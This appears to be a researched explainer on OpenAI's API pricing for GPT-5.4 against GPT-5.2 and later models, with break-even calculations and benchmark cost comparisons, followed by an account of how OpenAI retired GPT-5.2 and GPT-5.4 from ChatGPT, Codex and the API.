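On 31 July, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement for GPT-5.4 in Codex. People signed in to Codex with a ChatGPT account would lose GPT-5.4 a month later. By September, Terra was 20% cheaper than GPT-5.4 for both input and output. GPT-6 Sol followed on 22 September, with an even lower output price. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI attributed its price cuts to better ways of running its models and caching prompts.

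By November the mid-priced GPT-6.1 Terra cost $1 and $5, well under half the price of GPT-5.4. The flagship was still expensive, although GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that the lower price came with stricter cybersecurity safeguards.

OpenAI charges nothing extra to store a GPT-5.4 prompt in the cache, but for the GPT-6 models it charges at least 1.25 times the normal input rate. A program that uses a long prompt only once or twice therefore saves less than the headline prices suggest.

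### The price in December 2026

GPT-5.4 almost certainly still costs $2.50 for input, $0.25 for cached input and $15 for output, the prices in OpenAI's full list in September. By 31 October OpenAI's main price table had only GPT-6 models, but developers could still use the earlier ones at the rates on their model pages, according to Morph. In November OpenAI had a shutdown date for GPT-5.4 nano but none for GPT-5.4.

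The long-prompt surcharge probably still applies too. OpenAI used the same multipliers for GPT-5.5 and, in an autumn price list, for its GPT-6 models. The November tables have no separate long-prompt prices, which may mean OpenAI dropped the surcharge for its newest models. But the surcharge is listed on GPT-5.4's own page, so a developer with a 300,000-token prompt will probably pay it.

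## Whether the higher price paid for itself

OpenAI defended the price increase by saying that GPT-5.4 needs fewer tokens for many tasks. If so, a developer could pay more per token and still get a smaller bill. In one independent test, the same work cost 45% less with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2. It cost about the same in another test and 28% more in a third.

### How many tokens GPT-5.4 has to save

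The reduction in tokens needed to break even depends on the mix of input and output. The output price rose from $14 to $15 per million tokens, so a job that is all output breaks even if GPT-5.4 uses about 7% fewer tokens. The input price rose from $1.75 to $2.50, so a job that is all input needs 30% fewer. Other jobs fall in between if input and output shrink by the same proportion.

| Mix of tokens on GPT-5.2 | Fewer tokens needed to break even |
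|---|---|
| All output | 7% |
| 57% cached input, 23% new input, 20% output | 11% |
| 70% cached input, 20% new input, 10% output | 14% |
| 100,000 new input tokens, 10,000 output tokens | 21% |
| All input | 30% |

The 11% row uses the token mix of SPELL, an experimental coding agent that *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.4 at medium effort. The average task used 49,000 cached input tokens, 20,000 new input tokens and 17,000 output tokens. Output made up a fifth of the tokens and accounted for four-fifths of the cost.

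The 14% row uses a standard token mix from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. At that mix, the company lists a million tokens at $1.87 for GPT-5.2 and $2.17 for GPT-5.4.

Input often can't shrink. A contract, for example, is the same length whichever model reads it. The job with 100,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs $0.315 on GPT-5.2. On GPT-5.4, the input alone costs $0.25. That leaves $0.065, enough for about 4,300 output tokens, so output has to fall by 57% for the job to cost the same. If 90% of the input is cached, output has to fall by only 16%.

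Some jobs cost more on GPT-5.4 no matter how few output tokens it uses. If a job has I new input tokens and O output tokens on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 breaks even at (14O − 0.75I)/15 output tokens. That number reaches zero when the input is about 19 times as long as GPT-5.2's output. For example, a program that reads a 100,000-token document and returns a 500-token verdict on GPT-5.2 would cost more on GPT-5.4, however short the verdict became.

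Developers who leave reasoning effort at GPT-5.4's default of none also have little to gain, because there are no reasoning tokens to cut.

### OpenAI's evidence

In the launch announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 used "significantly fewer tokens" than GPT-5.2 to solve problems, but gave no overall figure for the saving. Its charts mostly show related measures, such as latency (the length of the wait). On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had lower latency than GPT-5.3-Codex at each level of reasoning effort. The latencies were simulated, and the comparison did not include GPT-5.2.

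For agents, OpenAI counted "tool yields", the number of times a model stops to wait for results from its tools. It also said that GPT-5.4 was more accurate than GPT-5.2 and took fewer turns on Toolathlon, a test of multi-step work with everyday software. Fewer turns should save money, because an agent resends its history at each turn. But turns vary in length, so the number of turns can't be converted into dollars.

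OpenAI did give an exact figure for tool search, a new API feature. Each of an agent's tools has a definition that describes what it does and how to call it. Developers used to put every definition in the prompt, which could add tens of thousands of tokens to each request. With tool search, GPT-5.4 gets a short list of the tools and looks up a full definition only when it needs one.

OpenAI tested this on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark made by the company Scale. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside services.) It ran the same tasks twice with the same 36 servers connected, once with every tool definition given to the model at the start and once with tool search. Tool search cut total tokens by 47% with the same accuracy.

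This is a well-controlled test of the feature, but it doesn't compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. The test represents an agent connected to dozens of services, such as an office assistant with access to email, calendars and databases. A chatbot with no tools or a coding agent with a single command-line tool would save nothing.

The cost saving may also be much smaller than 47%. Tool definitions are input that repeats from one request to the next, so caching already makes them cheap. A set of definitions 20,000 tokens long costs $0.05 the first time and half a cent when cached. If an agent has Artificial Analysis's mix of tokens and the whole 47% saving is in cached input, work that would have taken a million tokens costs $2.06 instead of $2.17, which is still 10% more than on GPT-5.2. If the saving were spread evenly over all types of tokens, the cost would be $1.15.

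The announcement also quotes a customer that used GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association websites. The customer reported about 70% fewer tokens per session and a 95% success rate on the first attempt, up from 73–79%. If every type of token fell by 70%, the savings would cover the price increase. But OpenAI chose the testimonial, and the customer compared GPT-5.4 with unnamed "prior CUA models" (computer-using agents), which may not have included GPT-5.2.

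### Independent measurements of cost

Three sets of results give a dollar cost for both models. Two are coding tests: Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and SWE-rebench (2026). The other is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports what the index cost to run.

| Test | Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change in cost |
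|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, per task | xhigh | $1.45 | $0.80 | −45% |
| SWE-rebench, per problem | medium | $0.62 | $0.63 | +2% |
| Intelligence Index, whole run | xhigh | $2,304 | $2,951 | +28% |

Vals AI's result is the most favorable to OpenAI. Its test gave the models 500 real software problems to fix using only a command line. GPT-5.4 used 968,000 tokens per task, 54% fewer than GPT-5.2's 2.09 million. The average token cost more, but the total cost and the time taken both nearly halved. Success rates were similar, at 78.2% for GPT-5.4 and 75.8% for GPT-5.2. The effort settings come from Vals AI's model pages, Vals AI (2025) for GPT-5.2 and *GPT 5.4 (xhigh)* for GPT-5.4.

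On SWE-rebench, which used 57 recent problems, GPT-5.4 needed 23% fewer tokens than GPT-5.2, but its higher price meant the two cost almost the same to run. GPT-5.4 solved 62.8% and GPT-5.2 solved 64.4%, a gap within the margin of error.

SWE-rebench also ran GPT-5.4 inside Codex, again at medium effort. That run used 87% more tokens per problem but cost slightly less, at $0.61, because 95% of the tokens were cached instead of 78%. Readers therefore can't tell much about the bill from a claim about token efficiency unless they know which tokens were saved.

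The Intelligence Index is the worst result for OpenAI. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, a 28% higher cost means that GPT-5.4 used somewhere between 10% fewer tokens and 20% more, which is not enough of a saving in either case. (The GPT-5.2 run was very probably at xhigh, the setting Artificial Analysis features for that model.)

DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* gave nearly the same total for GPT-5.4, $2,950, and concluded that the higher price "largely negated" the gain in efficiency. On Mowshowitz's figures, the higher price more than cancelled the gain. The article attributed the run to GPT-5.4 Pro, which must be a mistake, since Pro costs 12 times as much per token. It also reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same on the index for $892, less than a third of the cost.

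Reasoning effort can't explain the whole disagreement, because Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both used xhigh. The type of work probably matters more. A coding agent that needs fewer steps saves money because it produces less output and resends its history fewer times. A model answering a single hard question can save only by reasoning less. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of several benchmarks, found that reasoning typically made up 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models. If GPT-5.4 reasons for as long as GPT-5.2 about a hard science question, the developer pays the higher price with no savings to offset it.

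Many developers could save more by lowering the reasoning effort than by choosing between the two models. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that higher effort made GPT-5.4 more expensive without a matching gain in accuracy. On SWE-rebench, moving GPT-5.3-Codex from its normal setting to xhigh raised the cost per problem from $0.40 to $0.89 but the success rate only from 58.2% to 58.6%.

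For programmers, GPT-5.3-Codex is also a fairer comparison than GPT-5.2, since it was OpenAI's latest coding model before GPT-5.4. In Vals AI's test, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 78.0% of tasks at $0.46 each, so GPT-5.4 cost 74% more for practically the same result, though the two may have run at different effort settings. On SWE-rebench, GPT-5.4 cost 58% more than GPT-5.3-Codex but solved more problems.

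Smaller models can use more tokens too. GPT-5.4 mini is 70% cheaper per token than GPT-5.4, but in Vals AI's test it used 1.76 million tokens per task, so it cost only 36% less to run. GPT-5.4 nano was a much better bargain, solving 69.8% of the tasks for $0.10 each.

### The cost of a successful result

GPT-5.4 can cost less per completed task than GPT-5.2, despite its higher price, if it succeeds more often. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 47.3%. If GPT-5.4 used as many tokens as GPT-5.2 and all of them were input, the worst case for its price, each attempt would cost 43% more, but each completed task would cost about 10% less.

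GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 55.6% for GPT-5.2. That gain was too small to offset the higher price by itself, so each solved problem would cost at least 3% more unless GPT-5.4 used fewer tokens. On FinanceAgent, a test of financial analysis, GPT-5.4 scored 56.0%, lower than GPT-5.2's 59.5%.

The reduction in factual errors is harder to price. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain an error. For a law firm that checks every answer by hand, fewer errors could be worth far more than a few cents in tokens.

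### What GPT-5.4 Pro adds

The table gives OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro at xhigh effort. Pro's price is twelve times that of standard GPT-5.4. The last column gives the estimated cost of each extra correct answer from Pro, expressed as the number of standard GPT-5.4 attempts the same money would buy. The estimate assumes that the two models use the same number of tokens.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Cost of one extra correct answer |
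|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 27.1% | 38.0% | 100 attempts |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 73.3% | 83.3% | 110 attempts |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 82.7% | 89.3% | 170 attempts |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 52.1% | 58.7% | 170 attempts |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 47.6% | 50.0% | 460 attempts |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.8% | 94.4% | 690 attempts |
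| GDPval (office work) | 83.0% | 82.0% | No gain |
| Investment-banking spreadsheets | 87.3% | 83.6% | No gain |

For example, 100 BrowseComp questions on Pro cost as much as 1,200 on the standard model. Pro answers 6.6 more of the 100 correctly, and the extra cost equals 1,100 standard attempts, or 167 for each additional correct answer.

Pro helps most with problems that the standard model often fails, and hardly at all with routine professional work. It did slightly worse than the standard model on both office-work tests in the table, so these results give a company no reason to pay for Pro if it wants better spreadsheets.

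Measured costs for ARC-AGI-2 support the estimate. Usman Salis, citing ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported that GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% at $1.52 per task and Pro scored 83.3% at $16.41. OpenAI's table lists the standard model at 73.3%, measured at xhigh effort. Over 100 tasks, Pro costs $1,489 more and solves 9.3 more tasks, so each extra solution costs about $160, compared with an average of about $2 per solution for the standard model.

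Pro's bill there was 10.8 times the standard one, slightly less than the 12-fold price difference, so Pro evidently did not use more tokens.

Running the standard model repeatedly is a cheaper option for some problems. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.4 at xhigh reached 38% on FrontierMath when it had ten attempts at each problem, the same as Pro's score on Tier 4. Ten attempts cost less than one by Pro if the token counts are similar. But somebody has to recognize the correct answer among the ten. This is easy when a program can check the answer, as with code that has to pass a test, but much harder for a legal opinion.

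Developers who had been paying for GPT-5.2 Pro got the best deal from the launch. Standard GPT-5.4 costs about 90% less per token and scored higher on GDPval, by 83.0% to 74.1%, and on ARC-AGI-2, by 73.3% to 54.2%, although GPT-5.2 Pro ran the ARC-AGI-2 test at a lower effort setting. GPT-5.4 also scored higher on BrowseComp, by 82.7% to 77.9%, but OpenAI tested it later, after the company's search system and the web had changed. GPT-5.2 Pro still did better on the hardest mathematics, with 31.3% on FrontierMath Tier 4 against 27.1% for GPT-5.4.

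Matt Shumer, an early tester whom Mowshowitz quotes, had used Pro models for almost everything. With GPT-5.4, he mostly switched to the standard version and called Pro "overkill for almost every normal use-case". He was unusually enthusiastic about GPT-5.4 in general, but OpenAI's scores support his judgement of Pro.

Later models have far surpassed these March 2026 results. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra solved 95.4% of Vals AI's coding tasks at $0.40 each, half of what GPT-5.4 cost.

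## How GPT-5.2 Thinking was retired

In March, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.2 Thinking from ChatGPT on 5 June 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* put the retirement at 12 June and give no reason for the delay. By then, subscribers had already lost access to the model in Codex. Developers can still use it through the API.

### The planned date and the recorded date

When GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, OpenAI told paying users that they could keep choosing GPT-5.2 Thinking from Legacy Models for three months. The planned retirement date was 5 June, but the recorded date is 12 June.

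The other GPT-5.2 models had slightly different schedules. OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.2 Instant on 3 March, and The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 Thinking After GPT-5.3 Instant Update* gave 3 June as its retirement date. OpenAI set no date for GPT-5.2 Pro in the GPT-5.4 announcement. Eventually OpenAI listed all three models in one entry as no longer available "as of June 12".

That wording is consistent with an earlier removal. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a Plus subscriber wrote that the model disappeared after OpenAI changed the model picker on 10 June. Some people may therefore have had five extra days instead of seven.

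The new picker may also explain the delay. OpenAI was renaming the thinking settings for Plus and Pro users that week, and it would make sense to remove three old models from the menu at about the same time. This is a guess. In the 12 June entry, OpenAI said only that it had announced the retirement with GPT-5.3 Instant and that models generally stay for 90 days after a successor comes out. That rule doesn't explain the extra week, because it would have ended access to Instant on 1 June and to Thinking on 3 June.

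The delay harmed no one who had prepared for 5 June. But the release notes had no entry about a postponement, so a subscriber who still found GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT on 8 June could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had decided not to retire it.

OpenAI moved old GPT-5.2 conversations to the matching GPT-5.5 model rather than to GPT-5.4. It had released GPT-5.5 in April, while GPT-5.2 Thinking was still in Legacy Models. Users who had tested their work on GPT-5.4 in March therefore hadn't tested the model their old chats would continue on. OpenAI had also moved GPT-5.1 Thinking conversations to its newest model in March, which was GPT-5.4, instead of to GPT-5.2.

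### When access ended in each product

| Product | Model | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, signed in with ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 | 2 June 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot, except code review | GPT-5.2 | 5 June 2026 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 Instant, Thinking and Pro | 12 June 2026 (planned for 5 June for Thinking) |
| API | gpt-5.2-codex | 23 July 2026 |
| API | gpt-5.2-chat-latest (Instant) | 10 August 2026 |
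| API | gpt-5.2 (Thinking) | No date announced by 18 November 2026 |

Codex subscribers lost access to GPT-5.2 before other users did. OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex for them on the same day, and the loss of GPT-5.3-Codex caused most of the anger in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that offers models from several companies, and GitHub decides when to remove each one. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026), published on 1 May, said that both models would be removed on 1 June. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) gives the actual date as 5 June. OpenAI had originally planned to retire GPT-5.2 Thinking from ChatGPT on that same day. GitHub didn't explain the delay.

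GitHub's exception for code review also changed, from GPT-5.2-Codex in the May notice to GPT-5.2 in the June notice. The June notice is the better guide because GitHub published it on the day of the removal. GitHub recommended replacing GPT-5.2-Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its own Codex subscribers three days earlier.

Sources conflict on whether the 10 August API shutdown applied to gpt-5.2 or only to gpt-5.2-chat-latest. OpenAI lists API shutdowns in *Deprecations*. As of 3 August, its entry for 10 August named gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest, the API versions of the two Instant models. The list did not include gpt-5.2 itself.

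On 18 November, gpt-5.2 was still not on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. An unannounced shutdown would have broken OpenAI's promise of six months' notice, so the model has almost certainly remained available to developers.

A ChatGPT user who missed GPT-5.2 Thinking could still pay for it by the token through the API. For most people this is a poor substitute, because they would need an API account and a program to send the messages, and they would lose ChatGPT's memory and their place in existing conversations. The API is a much better option for a company that uses GPT-5.2 in its own software, and the ChatGPT retirement didn't affect that software.

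### Legacy Models in practice

OpenAI had promised to keep GPT-5.2 Thinking "in the model picker under the Legacy Models section". Less than two weeks later, on 17 March, it moved the older models behind the picker's new Configure button. People who had paid for continued access kept it, but they now had to know to click Configure to find the models.

Enterprise and Edu users saw older models in their picker only if an administrator had turned on "Enable legacy models", and using those models still counted toward the workspace's credits and limits. A separate setting controlled early access to new models, so a university could have early access to GPT-5.4 but no access to GPT-5.2 Thinking, or the reverse.

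In June, OpenAI's public list of legacy models, in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o3 Pro, but not GPT-5.2. According to the same page, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had already left ChatGPT in February. By November OpenAI had dropped the list and told customers to treat their workspace settings and model picker as the "source of truth". These are more reliable than the list, but the picker shows only which models are available today, not which will still be available next month.

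On 28 May OpenAI removed the Canvas editor from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. Paying users could keep using it for a limited time by switching to a legacy model. After OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 two weeks later, they could no longer choose that model for Canvas, but GPT-5.4 was still in the model picker.

### What users complained about

The Plus subscriber who started the forum thread had lost GPT-5.2 in both new and existing chats. The picker in the Android app offered GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 and o3, but had no Legacy Models option. A second Plus subscriber reported the same problem on an iPhone and on the website. At first, people in the thread thought the new picker might have a temporary fault, and the first user asked OpenAI's support team about it.

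That user preferred GPT-5.2 for personal conversations and found GPT-5.5 "a bit superficial", though good enough for work. The main complaint was the lack of warning. The user accepted that OpenAI would not keep old models forever, but wanted it to tell people inside ChatGPT before removing one, even 24 hours ahead, so that they could finish conversations and save what they needed.

In a later post in *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, the user accepted that OpenAI might have mentioned the retirement in its release notes, but argued that nobody should have to follow release notes to avoid losing a model. The user, a product designer, suggested putting the warning in the model picker or in the affected conversations.

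OpenAI did not mention when GPT-5.2 would be retired in its entries for the launches of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, in either the *ChatGPT Release Notes* or the *Model Release Notes*. On 28 May it announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 in both logs, but did not mention that GPT-5.2 Thinking was due to be retired eight days later. A subscriber who read every entry would have learned of the retirement on the day it was complete.

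OpenAI gave the retirement date for GPT-5.2 Thinking only in its March launch announcement for GPT-5.4. Users could easily miss it there, or forget it in the three months before the retirement.

Another forum member pointed the user to a passage on OpenAI's help page, in which OpenAI promised Plus and Pro subscribers 90 more days of GPT-5.2 Thinking from the release of GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so the model should have stayed available until 22 July, but OpenAI removed it on 12 June, 40 days early. The passage was still on the page on 16 June.

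The sentence clearly supports the users' reading and contradicts the date in the March announcement. The likely cause is careless editing. The page had earlier covered GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and 90 days from the launch of GPT-5.4 would be 3 June, close to the planned date. OpenAI may have replaced "GPT-5.4" with "GPT-5.5" throughout the page when updating it, which would have accidentally extended the promise by seven weeks.

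The first user also cited the 10 August date, which was a weaker basis for complaint. The user already suspected that the date applied only to the API, and it was for a different model from Thinking.

Codex users complained about cost as well as notice. One subscriber had used GPT-5.3-Codex as a cheaper model for basic patches and was now "blowing tokens like mad on simple stuff". This is believable because GPT-5.3-Codex cost little more than half as much per task as GPT-5.4 in Vals AI's coding test. Another user wrote that OpenAI had emailed customers about plans to end the cheaper models, but not on 2 June, and that OpenAI's page of models for subscribers still listed GPT-5.3-Codex. This user called the removal a breach of contract, which nothing in the thread supports, but an out-of-date list fits with the errors on the ChatGPT help pages.

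Forum threads like these are good evidence that something happened to particular people. Two subscribers on three platforms lost GPT-5.2 at about the same time, so a fault in one account is unlikely. The threads also show that at least some paying customers who cared about the model didn't know it was being retired. They can't show how many, because satisfied users and those who never noticed have no reason to post. They also can't show that GPT-5.2 was better at conversation than GPT-5.5, only that one person who had used both for a while thought so.

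### OpenAI's reasons

In its 12 June entry, OpenAI gave no specific reason for retiring GPT-5.2. It had explained its general policy two weeks earlier, in the notice about o3 and GPT-4.5, saying it was retiring older models with "limited usage" to better serve its newest ones. Even a model that few people use needs some computing capacity set aside for it.

For Codex there is a number. Thibault Sottiaux, of OpenAI's Codex team, reportedly put the usage affected by the June removal at under 1%.

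If that is right, it is a good reason for OpenAI to retire the models, and it suggests that the angry posts came from a small minority. But it doesn't measure how much the change hurt that minority. It is also a share of usage rather than of people, so someone who ran GPT-5.3-Codex for a few small fixes each day would count far less than someone who ran GPT-5.5 for hours, even if both relied on Codex equally.

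Low usage is partly a result of OpenAI's own choices. OpenAI makes the newest model the default and puts the old ones in a separate menu, so their share would fall even if people who tried both had no preference. A figure for Codex also doesn't measure usage in ChatGPT, where people used GPT-5.2 for very different purposes. OpenAI published no usage figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT when it retired the model.

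OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT in 2025 after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, as it recalled when announcing the model's retirement in January (OpenAI, 2026). It did not do the same for GPT-5.2. The *ChatGPT Release Notes* have no entry about restoring that model, at least through the end of October.

OpenAI gave its final notice of GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January and removed the model 15 days later, on 13 February. GPT-5.2 Thinking users had 92 days' notice of the planned date, and more in practice. By that measure OpenAI treated them well, but it failed to remind them of the retirement.

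### How the wait compared with other models

The table compares GPT-5.2 Thinking with other reasoning models, using dates from Leviim's *ChatGPT Models Explained*, a guide from a company that sells a ChatGPT browser extension. The second column shows the number of days before a successor came out, and the third shows the number of days from then until retirement.

| Model | As the newest model | After its successor | Total in ChatGPT |
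|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 97 days | 93 days | 190 days |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 29 days | 90 days | 119 days |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 84 days | 99 days | 183 days |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 77 days | 97 days | 174 days |

GPT-5.2 Thinking had the longest wait before retirement of the four, although the differences are small. It also spent more time as a legacy model than as the current one. OpenAI didn't add the 90-day rule to its release notes until 12 June, but it had been following a similar rule since at least February.

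The entry for GPT-5.5 is less certain than the others. Leviim reports that OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October, but the *ChatGPT Release Notes* have no entry for this. The count in the table starts on 9 July, when GPT-5.6 came out. But GPT-5.6 didn't replace GPT-5.5 Instant as the default until 6 August, and counting from that date gives only 69 days. OpenAI's rule doesn't define when a successor counts as "released", so it's unclear which date to use when a new model reaches some users a month after others.

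The rule also doesn't help with a model that has no obvious successor. On 28 May, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice that it would retire o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, on 26 August. The same day, it gave only 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, an older model that some people liked for writing. It said that both had limited usage but didn't explain why the notice periods differed. Its two logs gave different dates for GPT-4.5's retirement. The *Model Release Notes* had 27 June, but OpenAI removed the model on 26 June.

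OpenAI usually gives developers more notice than ChatGPT users. On 11 June, the day before it recorded the end of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, it announced that o3 and the original GPT-5 would leave the API on 11 December. That is six months' notice, twice what ChatGPT subscribers got for o3. The difference makes sense because a company may have to test and rewrite software before changing models, while a chat user only has to adjust to different answers. But the forum user had a point that people also build long-running work around a model in ChatGPT.

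A particular reasoning model will probably stay in ChatGPT for about six months and be the newest one for less than half of that time. The API is the safer choice for a project that needs the same model for longer.

### GPT-5.4's own retirement

OpenAI announced on 31 July that it would remove GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from Codex on 31 August for people signed in with ChatGPT. People who used Codex with an API key could keep both models. The notice applied only to Codex, although some news reports described it as the removal of GPT-5.4 from ChatGPT.

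OpenAI handled this removal better than the one in June. It gave a month's notice, named a replacement for each model and listed the places where an old model name might remain, such as saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Scheduled tasks are easy to forget because they run unattended.

The date when GPT-5.4 Thinking left the ordinary ChatGPT model picker is much harder to find. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so under the 90-day rule it should have removed GPT-5.4 on about 22 July. The *ChatGPT Release Notes* have no entry for the removal up to 30 October. That is only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 stayed, because the log also omits the April launch of GPT-5.5 Thinking and the retirement of GPT-5.5 in October.

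GPT-5.4 was still in the picker in June, when the forum user saw it. By late October it was no longer on OpenAI's help page on choosing a model, which covered GPT-6 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also wrote there that the GPT-6 rollout "does not retire older selectable models", without naming them. The rollout therefore didn't remove GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 may no longer have been available by then.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, both from late November, list several GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 models but not GPT-5.4. Leviim's guide describes GPT-5.4 as "replaced" in chat by GPT-5.6, rather than "retired", the word it uses for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The guide also notes that OpenAI doesn't publish a list of legacy models for individual plans.

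OpenAI most likely removed GPT-5.4 Thinking from ChatGPT in the second half of July. It had almost certainly done so by 14 October, since it would be unlikely to retire GPT-5.5 and keep the model before it. If the July date is right, GPT-5.4 Thinking was in ChatGPT for about 139 days and was the newest reasoning model for 49 of them.

Developers can still use GPT-5.4. On 18 November, OpenAI's list of upcoming API shutdowns included GPT-5.4 nano, which will shut down on 1 April 2027, but not GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice, so those three should work until at least the middle of May 2027.

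That is probably a safe assumption for planning, but it isn't guaranteed. OpenAI's policy allows a faster shutdown for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October, OpenAI also announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although both appear to be generally available models, which should have had six. If OpenAI gave similar notice for GPT-5.4 in early December, access would end in March.

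Developers can check for shutdown dates automatically instead of rereading the list. When a program requests the available models from the API, the response can include a shutdown date for each one, which a company can use to warn its staff. ChatGPT subscribers have no equivalent and may still first learn that a model is being retired when it disappears from the menu.
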